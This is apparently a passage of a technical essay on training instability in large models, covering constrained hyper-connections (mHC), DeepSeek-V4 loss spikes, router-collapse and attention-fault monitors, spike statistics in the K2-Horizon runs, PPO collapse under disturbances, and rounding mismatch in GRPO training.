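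They also compared pre-norm and post-norm in 18-layer translation models. At a learning rate of 0.001, two stabilised post-norm designs scored 26.89 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and pre-norm with scaled embeddings scored 26.67. At 0.003, both post-norm designs failed and the pre-norm model reached 26.94. The more stable design's main advantage was its ability to train at the higher rate.

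### Several streams instead of one

Pre-norm has a cost. *FLUID* (2026) describes a "seesaw": a strong shortcut keeps gradients flowing but makes neighbouring layers produce very similar vectors, while a weak one keeps the layers distinct but lets gradients vanish. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed to let the network learn the balance. Their design keeps n parallel residual streams, usually four, as the rows of a matrix X:

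X_new = B X + Cᵀ f(A X)

The row of weights A mixes the streams into one input for the sub-layer f, and the row C distributes the output of f over the streams. The n × n matrix B mixes the streams with one another and replaces the identity in an ordinary residual connection. All three depend partly on the current token.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reports that learning B alone lowered the loss by 0.022 nats, while learning all three parts lowered it by 0.027. Most of the benefit therefore comes from B, which is also the part that can disrupt the signal.

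A signal from the first layer reaches the last one through the product of all the B matrices in between, so their effects multiply. If each matrix enlarges the signal by 10%, it grows by a factor of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300, over 60 sub-layers. If each shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.2% of it is left. The gradient passes through the same matrices in reverse.

### Rows and columns that sum to one

Xie and colleagues' remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires every B to be doubly stochastic, which means that its entries are never negative and each row and each column sums to one. For two streams, such a matrix could be

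B = (0.9 0.1 ; 0.1 0.9)

where the semicolon separates the rows. Because the rows sum to one, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so no entry can exceed the largest one before. Because the columns sum to one, the total over all streams stays the same. The spectral norm of such a matrix is at most 1, so it cannot lengthen the signal or the gradient.

Any product of such matrices also has this property, so the guarantee holds at any depth. If **1** is the vector of ones, the row condition is B**1** = **1**, and for two such matrices B₁B₂**1** = B₁**1** = **1**. The same argument works for the columns, and the entries stay non-negative because they are sums of products of non-negative numbers. Applying the example matrix twice gives (0.82 0.18 ; 0.18 0.82), whose rows and columns still sum to one.

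The constraint doesn't prevent the differences between streams from shrinking. The example matrix multiplies the difference between its two streams by 0.8 at each sub-layer, which leaves about 0.00015% of the original difference after 60 sub-layers. New outputs keep the streams from becoming identical, but earlier differences still shrink. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) makes a related criticism, that double stochasticity restores stability but limits what the matrices can express, and proposes a different constraint.

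To produce such a matrix, the program exponentiates the learned entries to make them positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn. One round of rescaling turns (4 1 ; 1 1) into approximately (0.62 0.38 ; 0.29 0.71). The rows sum to one, but the columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10. Further rounds approach (0.67 0.33 ; 0.33 0.67). Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, so a small error remains. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) enforces the constraint exactly and reports slightly better accuracy in an image classifier, even against 30 rounds, but this comparison does not measure training failures.

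### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 27 billion parameters and 30 layers (60 sub-layers) on 262 billion tokens: one with ordinary residual connections, one with unconstrained hyper-connections and one with mHC. They measured the gain as the largest absolute row sum (for the signal) or column sum (for the gradient) of the product of the B matrices, averaged over the tokens of a sequence.

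| | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 1 by design | About 3,000 | About 1.6 |
| Loss surge | No | Around step 12,000 | No |
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |

A gain of about 14% per sub-layer compounds to 3,000 over the depth of the network. The mHC model's gain is 1.6 because stopping after 20 rounds leaves an error that accumulates.

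The final loss with mHC was 0.021 nats lower than with ordinary connections, and training took 6.7% longer. mHC's advantage shrank only slightly as model size increased from 3 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. The unconstrained model also finished training, and it beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks despite the surge. A developer who chose the more stable of these two designs would therefore have picked the worse model.

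### Did the gain cause the surge?

The comparison supports the claim that something in unconstrained hyper-connections caused the surge, because only the model that used them had one. It doesn't isolate the effect of the gain, because mHC also makes the weights in A and C non-negative and bounded, and computes all three sets of weights from the four streams together instead of from each one separately. Each design had only one 27-billion-parameter run. Xie and colleagues report the gain by layer but not by training step, so we can't tell whether the gain rose before step 12,000.

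The run's settings make some of Adam's own failures less likely. With β₂ = 0.95, the second-moment estimate adapted quickly, and ε = 10⁻²⁰ was far too small to freeze layers in the way Molybog and colleagues describe.

A large gain isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose every B multiplied all the streams by 1.1. The final streams would be about 300 times too large, but the normalisation before the output layer would divide both them and the gradient by that factor. The gradient would be nearly normal for the first layers and about 300 times too small for the last ones, so the last layers would be wasted, but the gradient wouldn't explode.

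An explosion requires something more, such as cancellation between streams. If two streams grow large with opposite signs, their sum can stay small. The normalisation then magnifies this sum, along with any change in the streams that no longer cancels. A gain that jumps from one batch to the next could also destabilise training. The non-negative weights in mHC prevent the mixing from creating cancellation, whatever the gain. Xie and colleagues give this as their reason for constraining A and C.

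Two further runs could separate these possibilities:

- Keep mHC but multiply every B by 1.14, which gives a total gain of about 2,600 without any negative weights. If training stayed smooth, a uniform gain of this size would not be enough to cause a surge.
- Keep the original A and C and constrain only B. If the surge disappeared, the unconstrained B matrices would be a necessary part of the cause.

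*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that in trained language models, B often stayed close to the identity after an early phase, and one dominant stream held most of the signal and most of the interpretable features. If B barely mixes the streams, it is surprising that learning it brings most of the benefit, or that it amplifies anything 3,000-fold. The amplification is easier to reconcile with this finding, because a matrix whose entries are within 14% of the identity looks harmless in any one layer, but small deviations can compound across layers. Predicting such a failure therefore requires measuring the product of the matrices over the whole depth.

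### Averaging over earlier layers

Another design limits the size of the signal by replacing the sum with an average. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from the Kimi team start from the observation that a pre-norm stream keeps growing with depth. If all outputs have the same size and are unrelated, the stream grows with the square root of the number of sub-layers, and each new output makes up a smaller share of it. The team calls this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

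In their design, each layer computes softmax weights over the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and takes the weighted average as its input. The weights sum to one, as *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, so the average can't be larger than the largest vector that goes into it. The row condition in mHC gives the same protection. Large vectors could still receive all the weight, so the design normalises the vectors before it computes the weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model with a version of the design that uses fewer computing resources, notes that learned gains in the normalisation can partly undo its effect. The model's developers kept these gains because they improved performance.

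According to a reader's notes on *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi team found that output sizes stayed bounded and gradients were nearly even across depth. The design should produce both results, but they don't show whether it reduces spikes or allows higher learning rates. The design also protects only the path between layers. The 450-million-parameter model with rounding errors in BF16 attention still failed, even though it also combined earlier outputs with learned weights.

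### Spikes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek then used mHC in its next large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, each trained on more than 32 trillion tokens with four streams and 20 rounds of rescaling. Pro has 61 layers, or 122 sub-layers. Growth of 14% per sub-layer, which would explain the gain in the smaller model, would compound to a factor of about 12 million in Pro, so some control of B was a sensible precaution.

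Loss spikes occurred anyway, and returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped them only temporarily. The developers found that the spikes always came with outliers, extremely large values, in the mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, the experts. The routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

The spikes in the V4 runs don't contradict the theory behind mHC. In the formula X_new = BX + Cᵀf(AX), the constraint stops B from enlarging what is already in the streams and limits the weights in C, but it doesn't limit f, so a single expert can still add a huge vector. The runs show that controlling the gain of the residual path is not enough to prevent spikes. They can't show how much mHC helped, because every V4 model used it and the developers switched to the Muon optimizer in the same generation.

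One of the developers' two remedies limits the experts directly. Each expert multiplies two intermediate vectors entry by entry. The developers clamped the entries of one vector to between −10 and 10 and capped those of the other at 10, so no entry of the product can exceed 100 in absolute value. They report that this eliminated the outliers without harming performance.

The other, Anticipatory Routing, breaks a possible feedback loop between the router and the rest of the network. The network processes each batch with its current weights but uses expert choices computed some steps earlier, with the weights it had then. An update that distorts the network's vectors therefore can't immediately change which experts receive them. Running in this mode takes about 20% longer, so the system uses it only temporarily after a spike, along with a short rollback to an earlier checkpoint.

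The developers' earlier experience is a rough control for this remedy. Going back to a checkpoint did not prevent further spikes, but going back and using older routing choices did, which suggests that the timing of the routing matters. The evidence would be stronger if the two approaches had been compared from the same checkpoint, on the same batches, and with the clamp on for both or off for both. The report includes no such comparison and no spike counts, and the developers say they don't yet understand why either remedy works.

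## Expert routers and warnings before the loss rises

The router that DeepSeek's developers suspected of worsening their V4 spikes can also fail through a feedback loop. An expert that is chosen slightly more often gets more training, becomes more useful and is then chosen even more often. In *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signals of this failure and of rounding faults in attention. When they deliberately introduced an attention fault, one signal changed about 17,000 steps before the loss diverged. The experiment shows that the signal detects that fault, but not that ordinary runs fail the same way or that false alarms would be rare.

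### How a leading expert pulls ahead

A router gives expert i the score s_i = w_i·x for a token with vector x, where w_i holds that expert's router weights. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i. The few experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by these probabilities. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes router collapse as a state in which the router selects only a small subset of the experts, so the model works almost like one without experts.

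Huang and colleagues simplify the layer by letting every expert contribute to every token. The gradient of the loss with respect to s_i is then

p_i(q_i − q̄)

where q_i is the rate at which the loss would rise if the layer's output contained more of expert i's output, and q̄ is the average of the q_i, weighted by p_i. An expert with a below-average q_i has a negative gradient, so gradient descent raises its score.

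Suppose two experts have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their q_i are −0.2 and 0. Then q̄ is −0.12 and the gradients are −0.048 and 0.048, so the next step widens the first expert's lead. If both had the same q_i, the gradients would be zero, so the lead grows only if the leader is also more useful for the token. Training tends to make the leader more useful, because the gradient for an expert's own parameters is proportional to p_i, and an expert that the router doesn't select for a token gets no gradient from that token.

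Developers commonly counter this loop with an auxiliary loss, which penalises probability given to busy experts.

### Learning rate, batch size and routing entropy

The margin is the gap between the leading expert's score and a competitor's. One step of SGD changes it on average by

η(γ − λβ)

where γ is the push from the language-modelling loss, β is the opposing push from the auxiliary loss, and λ is the auxiliary loss's coefficient. The random part of the change has a variance of about η²σ²/B, where B is the number of sequences in the batch and σ² is the variance from a single sequence. A higher learning rate therefore amplifies an existing trend, and a smaller batch adds noise. Cutting the batch from 384 sequences to 24 makes the typical random change four times as large.

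Huang and colleagues measure concentration by the entropy of each token's routing probabilities, as Zhai and colleagues did for attention weights. With 128 experts, its maximum is 4.85. If the scores are nearly equal, the entropy for n experts is approximately

ln n − ‖δ‖²/(2n)

where δ lists the scores after subtracting their mean. Because δ enters as a square, random changes around equal scores lower the entropy whatever their direction. If the leader is also gaining ground, later steps can enlarge a lead that began as noise.

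The team tested these predictions in a revised version of the paper, *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a model that uses 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token, with a router that picks six of 128 experts. In runs without the auxiliary loss, at learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.05, higher rates made the entropy fall earlier, fall further and stay lower. With the auxiliary loss, the entropy in several runs recovered after about 1,000 steps, but at a rate of 0.05 it stayed low.

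Whether the entropy recovered also depended on batch size. At a learning rate of 0.001, it recovered with batches of 96 and 384 sequences but stayed reduced with 24. At 0.01, it recovered only with 384.

These results agree with the predicted directions, but the derivation covers only single steps of plain SGD from a given state, and Huang and colleagues caution that it doesn't rank whole runs. They also don't report how long before a failure entropy falls. Low entropy and failure could be separate effects of the learning rate. A rate of 0.05 is 100 times the rate in their attention experiments, and such high rates can also make attention or output logits explode.

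Changing the router directly gives better evidence about the cause of collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that freezing the router prevented routing collapse, so the router's own updates were necessary for collapse in those runs. Adding noise to the router also prevented collapse, though the fixes differed in how capable the model could become. Li, Jin and colleagues report that one safeguard, a penalty on large router scores called router z-loss, makes the last layer's experts collapse if its coefficient is large.

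### Concentrated routing without failure

The June version of the paper also monitors how similar the experts' router weights are, using the average cosine between pairs of w_i. A related measure, centred conditioning, is the ratio

ε = max‖w_i − w̄‖ / ‖w̄‖

where w̄ is the mean of the w_i. A small ε means that the weights differ little compared with what they share, and the similarity is then at least 1 − ε²n/(n − 1). With 128 experts and ε = 0.5, it is at least 0.75.

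However, adding the same vector to every w_i shifts all of a token's scores equally, so it can increase the similarity without changing the routing. The revised version therefore favours entropy and supports this choice with measurements of released models.

| Model | Weight similarity | Entropy, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.000 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.505 | 94.4% |
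| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.163 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (preview) | 0.180 | 49.3% |

The first two models have very different similarities but the same entropy. DeepSeek's model has low entropy mainly in its deeper layers, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is a feature of the design or a side effect of training. An alarm tuned on the other three models would go off for DeepSeek's model, even though that model finished training.

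Low entropy also doesn't imply uneven load. If the router assigned each token to a single expert with probability one but spread the tokens evenly over the experts, the entropy for each token would be zero and the load would be perfectly balanced.

Uneven load isn't always harmful either. In one run in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), the busiest expert received almost 20 times an even share of the tokens, yet the loss stayed close to that of a comparable dense model. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), accuracy varied about as much between runs with a collapsed router as between runs with a repaired one. Among three runs with the original router, the most collapsed had the highest accuracy. These experiments are small, but a monitor that treated every concentrated router as failing would have raised false alarms in them.

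### The spectrum of attention updates

For attention, Huang and colleagues start from Qiu and Yao's finding that rounding errors in FlashAttention can keep pushing the query weights in the same few directions. The total effect of such a push soon outweighs that of random errors, just as persistent movement outweighs unrelated steps when rows grow under Muon. After 10,000 samples, a push one tenth the size of the random errors has contributed ten times as much as they have.

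The team therefore takes the change in a weight matrix over 500 steps and measures how evenly it is spread over different directions. If the change has singular values σ_i, the share of each direction is p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j², and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

A common alternative, the stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square.

| Singular values | Effective rank | Stable rank |
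|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 3, √3, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The last two matrices have the same stable rank, but only the effective rank reflects that the second of them uses fewer directions.

Attention logits depend on the query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The team also monitors the change in this product, which is approximately

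ΔW_Q W_Kᵀ + W_Q ΔW_Kᵀ

This needs no change to the attention program, whereas reading the largest attention logit does.

### Lead times after injected faults

In the June version, the injected fault cleared the lowest bits of BF16 numbers in attention's backward pass. The effective rank of the query-key change collapsed at about step 5,000, and the effective rank of the weight updates collapsed at about step 13,000. Router entropy stayed in its healthy range until the loss diverged at about step 22,000.

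The revised version tests three strengths of the fault in the 8-billion-parameter model. The fault truncates the attention output and its gradient in the backward pass, keeping only two, one or zero bits after the leading bit. Normal BF16 keeps seven, so it stores 1.9 as about 1.898. The table compares the effective rank of the query-key change with that of a healthy run.

| Bits kept | 1.9 becomes | Drop in effective rank | Loss starts to rise |
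|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 9.9% at step 35,000 | No rise reported |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25.8% at step 35,000 | Step 36,000 |
| 0 | 1 | About 13% at step 15,000 | Step 19,000 |

Under the strongest fault, the loss and the gradient norm were still falling at step 15,000, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was still improving. The effective rank of the weights themselves was 97% of its value in the healthy run, because the initial weights mask recent changes. Router entropy differed from the healthy run's by less than 0.6%. Conversely, removing the auxiliary loss at low learning rates changed the router's entropy curve by about 16% but the attention signal by less than 2%. The two signals can therefore help engineers tell whether attention or the router has changed.

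The lead time depends on the fault. In the June experiment, the query-key signal appeared 8,000 steps before the weight-update signal. In the revised version, the two signals deviated by similar amounts under the strongest fault, and the query-key signal was clearer only under the milder faults.

All three faults are also much cruder than ordinary rounding. Dropping every bit after the leading one can nearly halve a number and never increases its size, whereas rounding to the nearest BF16 number changes it by at most 0.4%, in either direction. The experiments show that the spectrum responds to a large, persistent bias. A natural rounding fault might produce a less clear or later signal.

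The run that kept two bits also shows how hard it is to choose a threshold for an alarm. Its effective rank had fallen by 9.9% with no reported rise in the loss, which could be an early warning or a false alarm. A threshold of 12% would separate this run from the other two, but we can choose it only because we already know how the runs ended. The comparison also needs a healthy run with the same settings, because healthy updates can have low rank too. Engineers training a very large model rarely have such a run.

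Huang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and even a low one would matter in a long training run. The largest *K2-Horizon* model took 450,000 steps to pretrain. Checking a signal every 500 steps would mean 900 checks, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about nine false alarms.

### When spikes occur in ordinary runs

A warning signal would have to predict spikes like those recorded in ordinary runs. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter dense model by the team that later trained the *K2-Horizon* family. According to *K2-Horizon*, the vast majority of the older model's spikes fell in the first 40% of training, compared with 52% of spikes for the 32-billion-parameter model, its closest counterpart in the new family. If spikes were spread evenly, 40% would fall in that period, so the newer model had only slightly more of them early on.

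Both counts include spikes on abandoned branches, which are stretches of training that engineers discarded by going back to a checkpoint.

| Model | Learning rate after warm-up | Spikes in first 40% | Spikes kept | Spikes on abandoned branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | Decays | 91% | 65 | 2 |
| 3.7 billion | Constant | 46% | 225 | 1 |
| 7 billion | Constant | 43% | 403 | 106 |
| 32 billion | Constant | 52% | 100 | 5 |
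| 36 billion | Constant | 67% | 30 | 3 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | Constant | 49% | 83 | 184 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | Constant | 62% | 71 | 38 |

Leaving out the abandoned branches would hide most of the largest model's instability in its first phase, but including them overstates it, because a spike that returns when the run resumes is counted again each time.

The developers suspect that spikes came later in the new family because most of its models kept a constant learning rate, while *K2-V2*'s rate decayed. The 0.9-billion-parameter model fits this explanation, since its rate also decayed and its spikes came early. But it is also the smallest model, has its own tokenizer and has the highest peak learning rate, and *K2-V2* is about twice the size of its counterpart. Training the same model with both schedules would be a fairer test.

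### How much warning the gradient norm gave

The team also estimated how well the gradient norm predicted the start of a spike in the 375-billion-parameter model. Each standard deviation of increase in the logarithm of the norm during the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps before a spike had no measurable effect. The developers note that the late rise may already be part of the spike.

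An alarm based on this signal would nearly always be false. In the first phase, the final run had one spike per 2,500 steps. After an increase of two standard deviations, the chance of a spike starting at a given step would rise to only about 1 in 700. The gradient norm gave earlier warning in the BF16 attention failure, where it rose over billions of tokens, so its usefulness depends on the kind of failure.

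### Prediction and explanation

A signal can predict a failure without helping to cause it. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, compute a risk score from a single forward pass before training starts. Such a score can identify risky settings, but even an accurate one would not show what later goes wrong. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) notes that activations and gradient norms often grow before a failure. That growth also does not show what goes wrong.

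The injected attention fault concentrates the updates and also makes the gradients wrong, so the concentration may be a by-product. We also don't know whether the warning comes early enough to help. Removing the fault at step 15,000, while the loss still looked normal, would show whether the run could recover.

*K2-Horizon* reports a series of restarts that serves as a test on a naturally occurring failure. Near step 199,555 in the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Engineers resumed the run from step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within a few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed this point without a spike. Four later resumes from step 199,500, presumably using a checkpoint saved on the new branch, also passed it without a spike. More spikes followed within about 1,000 steps, so the rollback had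 not made the run stable in general.

If the replays used the same batches, they provide the control that the PaLM replay lacked. The spike usually returned when training restarted from the same checkpoint with the same data, but not when it restarted from a slightly different state. In that case, the first checkpoint must already have been vulnerable, 38 steps before the spike. A useful warning signal should differ between the two versions of step 199,500. If the signal measures a cause, changing that quantity alone in the first version should prevent the spike.

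## PPO, SAC and TD3 after the same disturbance

A brief jump in the learning rate can permanently ruin training with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, while training with two others, SAC and TD3, continues. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports this contrast as evidence that stability varies independently of performance. But the algorithms differ in too many ways for the contrast to identify a cause. Studies of what fails inside PPO, and of similar training in language models, come closer to identifying one.

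### One learning-rate spike

In reinforcement learning, a network called the policy chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization) collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes several passes over it and then discards it. It clips updates to keep them small, so an action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved about 20% in the desired direction. SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) instead store up to a million past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. SAC also rewards its policy for entropy, or randomness in its choices, while TD3 trains a deterministic policy and adds noise to explore.

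Zhang and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. 30% of the way through training, they multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps. PPO had been performing comparably to the other two, but its performance collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 kept learning. PPO also did worst when they added noise to the actions or rescaled the rewards.

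The disturbance may not have been equally large for all three algorithms. SAC and TD3 usually make one update per environment step, so ten steps would mean ten updates at the higher rate. With common settings, PPO makes 320 updates on each batch of experience. If each of PPO's ten steps was a whole batch, PPO made 3,200 updates at the higher rate. Zhang and colleagues don't say what they count as a step. They mention multiple seeds and 2,400 disturbed reinforcement-learning runs, but not how many seeds each comparison had.

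Training often recovered from early disturbances, but the effects of late ones were frequently irreversible. The algorithms differed most clearly when the disturbance came at 30% to 50% of training, so a comparison made in that window is likely to overstate the usual difference between them.

The replay buffer could explain the contrast even if the networks respond to the spike in the same way. After the spike, PPO collects all its new experience with the damaged policy. The runs lasted 1 to 3 million steps, so 30% of the way through, the buffers of SAC and TD3 could still hold everything collected before the spike. Emptying SAC's buffer when the spike hits would test this. If SAC then collapsed too, the stored experience must have protected it in the original runs.

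A replay buffer doesn't always make an algorithm stable. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022), PPO adapted when the rewards changed gradually but got worse when they changed abruptly. DQN, which uses a replay buffer as SAC and TD3 do, failed under every change.

### StabilityBench and the meta-state

The HalfCheetah test is part of StabilityBench, a system for disturbing training runs in four ways.

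| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | Tenfold learning rate for ten steps, gradients rescaled by up to 20% |
| Data or environment | Noise in observations or actions, 5% of text tokens masked |
| Parameters | Noise added to the weights, one layer reset |
| Learning signal | Noise in rewards, 10% of gradient signs flipped |

Zhang and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2 language models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters. All the runs used AdamW with the same settings, so they can't show whether one optimizer is more stable than another. The larger models were more fragile when the team disturbed the optimization, but all three sizes used the same learning rate, 0.0005. Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models diverge at lower learning rates, so the 774-million-parameter model may already have been closer to the rate at which it diverges.

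To summarise the state of a run, the team trained a small recurrent network on records of undisturbed runs, including their losses, gradients and optimizer statistics. Its internal vector h_t is the "meta-state". If the disturbance begins at step t₀, the meta-state deviation is

max ‖h_t − h_{t₀}‖, over the 500 steps after t₀

| Disturbance | Steps to recover | Meta-state deviation | Spike intensity |
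|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate spike | No delay | 3.22 | 5.01 |
| Weight noise | No delay | 3.60 | 6.98 |
| Flipped gradients | 113 | 8.35 | 219.30 |

StabilityBench flips gradients only in language models, so the table presumably describes the GPT-2 runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deviations in the meta-state systematically precede collapse. They say their analysis is retrospective and they don't claim to predict failures.

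Even the retrospective claim is hard to assess. The disturbance changes the losses and gradients that feed the meta-state, so the deviation would rise whether or not a collapse followed. The runs with flipped gradients returned to their earlier performance after 113 steps, yet the rule for irreversible collapse counts a run as collapsed once its performance has stayed low for 100 steps. Spike intensity, a simpler measure, also separates the flipped gradients from the other two disturbances by a factor of more than 30, compared with little more than 2 for the meta-state. The learned meta-state may still be useful if different failures show up in different signals, but the results in this table don't justify preferring it to spike intensity.

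The team also found that gradient coherence, which measures how well the gradients of different batches align, fell sharply right after every type of disturbance. They interpret this drop as a shared boundary between stable and unstable training. But flipping gradient signs lowers coherence even when the model hasn't changed. If each entry independently changes sign with a probability of 10%, the expected dot product of two gradients drops to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of its original value. If coherence drops after every type of disturbance, it also drops in runs that recover without delay, so the drop alone can't make training fail.

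### Does randomness protect training?

Zhang and colleagues propose that controlled randomness stabilises training, citing policy entropy in reinforcement learning and gradient coherence in language models as examples. These examples conflict, because higher policy entropy means more randomness, whereas high gradient coherence means that gradients vary little from batch to batch.

The evidence that an entropy bonus helps is also weak. SAC gave entropy a weight of 0.2 and PPO gave it 0.01, which fits the proposal, but TD3 had no entropy term and survived the spike too, so the bonus isn't necessary for survival. Testing whether it helps would require varying only this weight within SAC and within PPO.

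High entropy can accompany a collapse. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated movement tasks, with five seeds per setting and no outside disturbance. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the movement tasks. In the collapsed policies it examined, most neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input. These policies then chose almost uniformly among their actions in every situation, so their entropy was high only because they could no longer distinguish between situations.

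### Why clipping fails to protect PPO

Moalla and colleagues traced the collapse to the policy's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. The inputs to this layer's neurons grew in every task. In most tasks, the rank of the features (the number of directions needed to capture 99% of their variance) eventually fell. More passes over each batch of experience made both changes happen sooner. In the Atari game Phoenix, the critic, a separate network that estimates future reward, still had high-rank features when the policy collapsed, so it didn't cause the collapse there.

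Clipping limits each state's updates separately, so it can prevent such a drastic change only if an update for one state has little effect on the others. When the features collapse to a single direction, every update affects every state.

Moalla and colleagues show this with two states and two actions. Suppose the only remaining feature is 1 in state x and 2 in state y, both actions start with a probability of 0.5, and the first action is better in both states. With a clipping limit of 20%, its probability should stop at 0.6. If d is the difference between the weights of the two actions, that probability is

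1/(1 + e^(−d)) in state x and 1/(1 + e^(−2d)) in state y

State y reaches 0.6 first, at d = 0.20, and stops contributing to the gradient. State x is only at 0.55 by then, so its updates keep raising d until state x also reaches 0.6, at d = 0.41. This raises state y to 0.69, an increase of 38% instead of 20%.

The same thing seems to happen in real runs, where probability ratios went far outside the limits around the time of the collapse. The networks had also become worse at fitting new targets, which would explain why the policies didn't recover.

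To test this explanation, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the hidden neurons, which they call proximal feature optimization (PFO). In the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO raised the rank, kept the probability ratios closer to their limits and eliminated the collapses. This supports their explanation, but PFO also restrains the whole network in addition to preserving its features. A useful control would lower the learning rate until the policy changed as slowly as it does with PFO. If the control still collapsed, slower change alone could not explain PFO's benefit.

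Sharing all hidden layers between the policy and the critic helped in games with frequent rewards but made the policy collapse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Randomly hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. This test isolates the effect of rare rewards much better than comparing two games, which differ in many other ways.

### Adam when the data change

In 2023, Dohare and colleagues blamed PPO's collapses partly on Adam. According to the summary in *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), they argued that Adam can make sudden large changes to the weights when the data shift, even if the gradients are small. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) points out that in PPO these shifts occur between batches of experience.

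The effect follows from Adam's two averages. Suppose a parameter's gradients have been close to zero for a long time and then settle at a new value g. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the size of the update after t steps, in units of the learning rate, is

(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

This ratio peaks at 6.6 after 12 steps. Since g cancels out, a small gradient produces an equally large update, provided it is well above the old gradients and above ε. If β₂ is also 0.9, the ratio never exceeds 1, as in the optimizer of Peng and colleagues.

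The proposed remedy is to give both of Adam's moving averages the same decay rate. Moalla and colleagues tried this, as well as resetting the averages after every new batch of experience. In the Atari games, both changes slowed the growth in the hidden layer and raised the rank, but neither prevented collapse. In the car-racing study, PPO with both decay rates at 0.99 learned very quickly but then still collapsed. Adam's moving averages therefore seem to contribute to the failure without being its only cause.

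### Two programs, two policies

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. One program, the sampler, generates the answers quickly, and another, the trainer, computes the gradients. Both have the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders, so rounding gives them slightly different probabilities, a problem that doesn't arise in HalfCheetah.

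Let p_i be the trainer's probability for token i, q_i the sampler's, and s_i the gradient of ln p_i. Because the trainer's probabilities always add up to one, Σ p_i s_i is zero. But the sampler chooses the tokens, and Σ q_i s_i is generally not zero. If all tokens are equally good, with an advantage A over the average reward, the expected update should be zero but is instead

A Σ q_i s_i

For example, suppose the trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The derivative of ln p_i with respect to the first token's logit is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. Its average under the sampler is 0.1, so the logit drifts by 0.1A times the learning rate even if both tokens have the same advantage A. The average would be zero if the sampler used the trainer's probabilities. Rounding in attention similarly leaves a remainder in a sum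 that should be zero, and that remainder changes the weights.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) credits this analysis to Marek and Ryabinin. PPO's clipping doesn't remove the drift because it acts on the ratio of the trainer's new probabilities to its old ones. If the trainer computes both, that ratio starts at exactly one, however much the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's.

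### Replacing BF16 with FP16

A simple way to shrink the mismatch is to round less. The FP16 format takes as much memory as BF16 but has 11 significant bits instead of 8, which makes rounding errors eight times smaller. But it can't represent numbers above about 65,000. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

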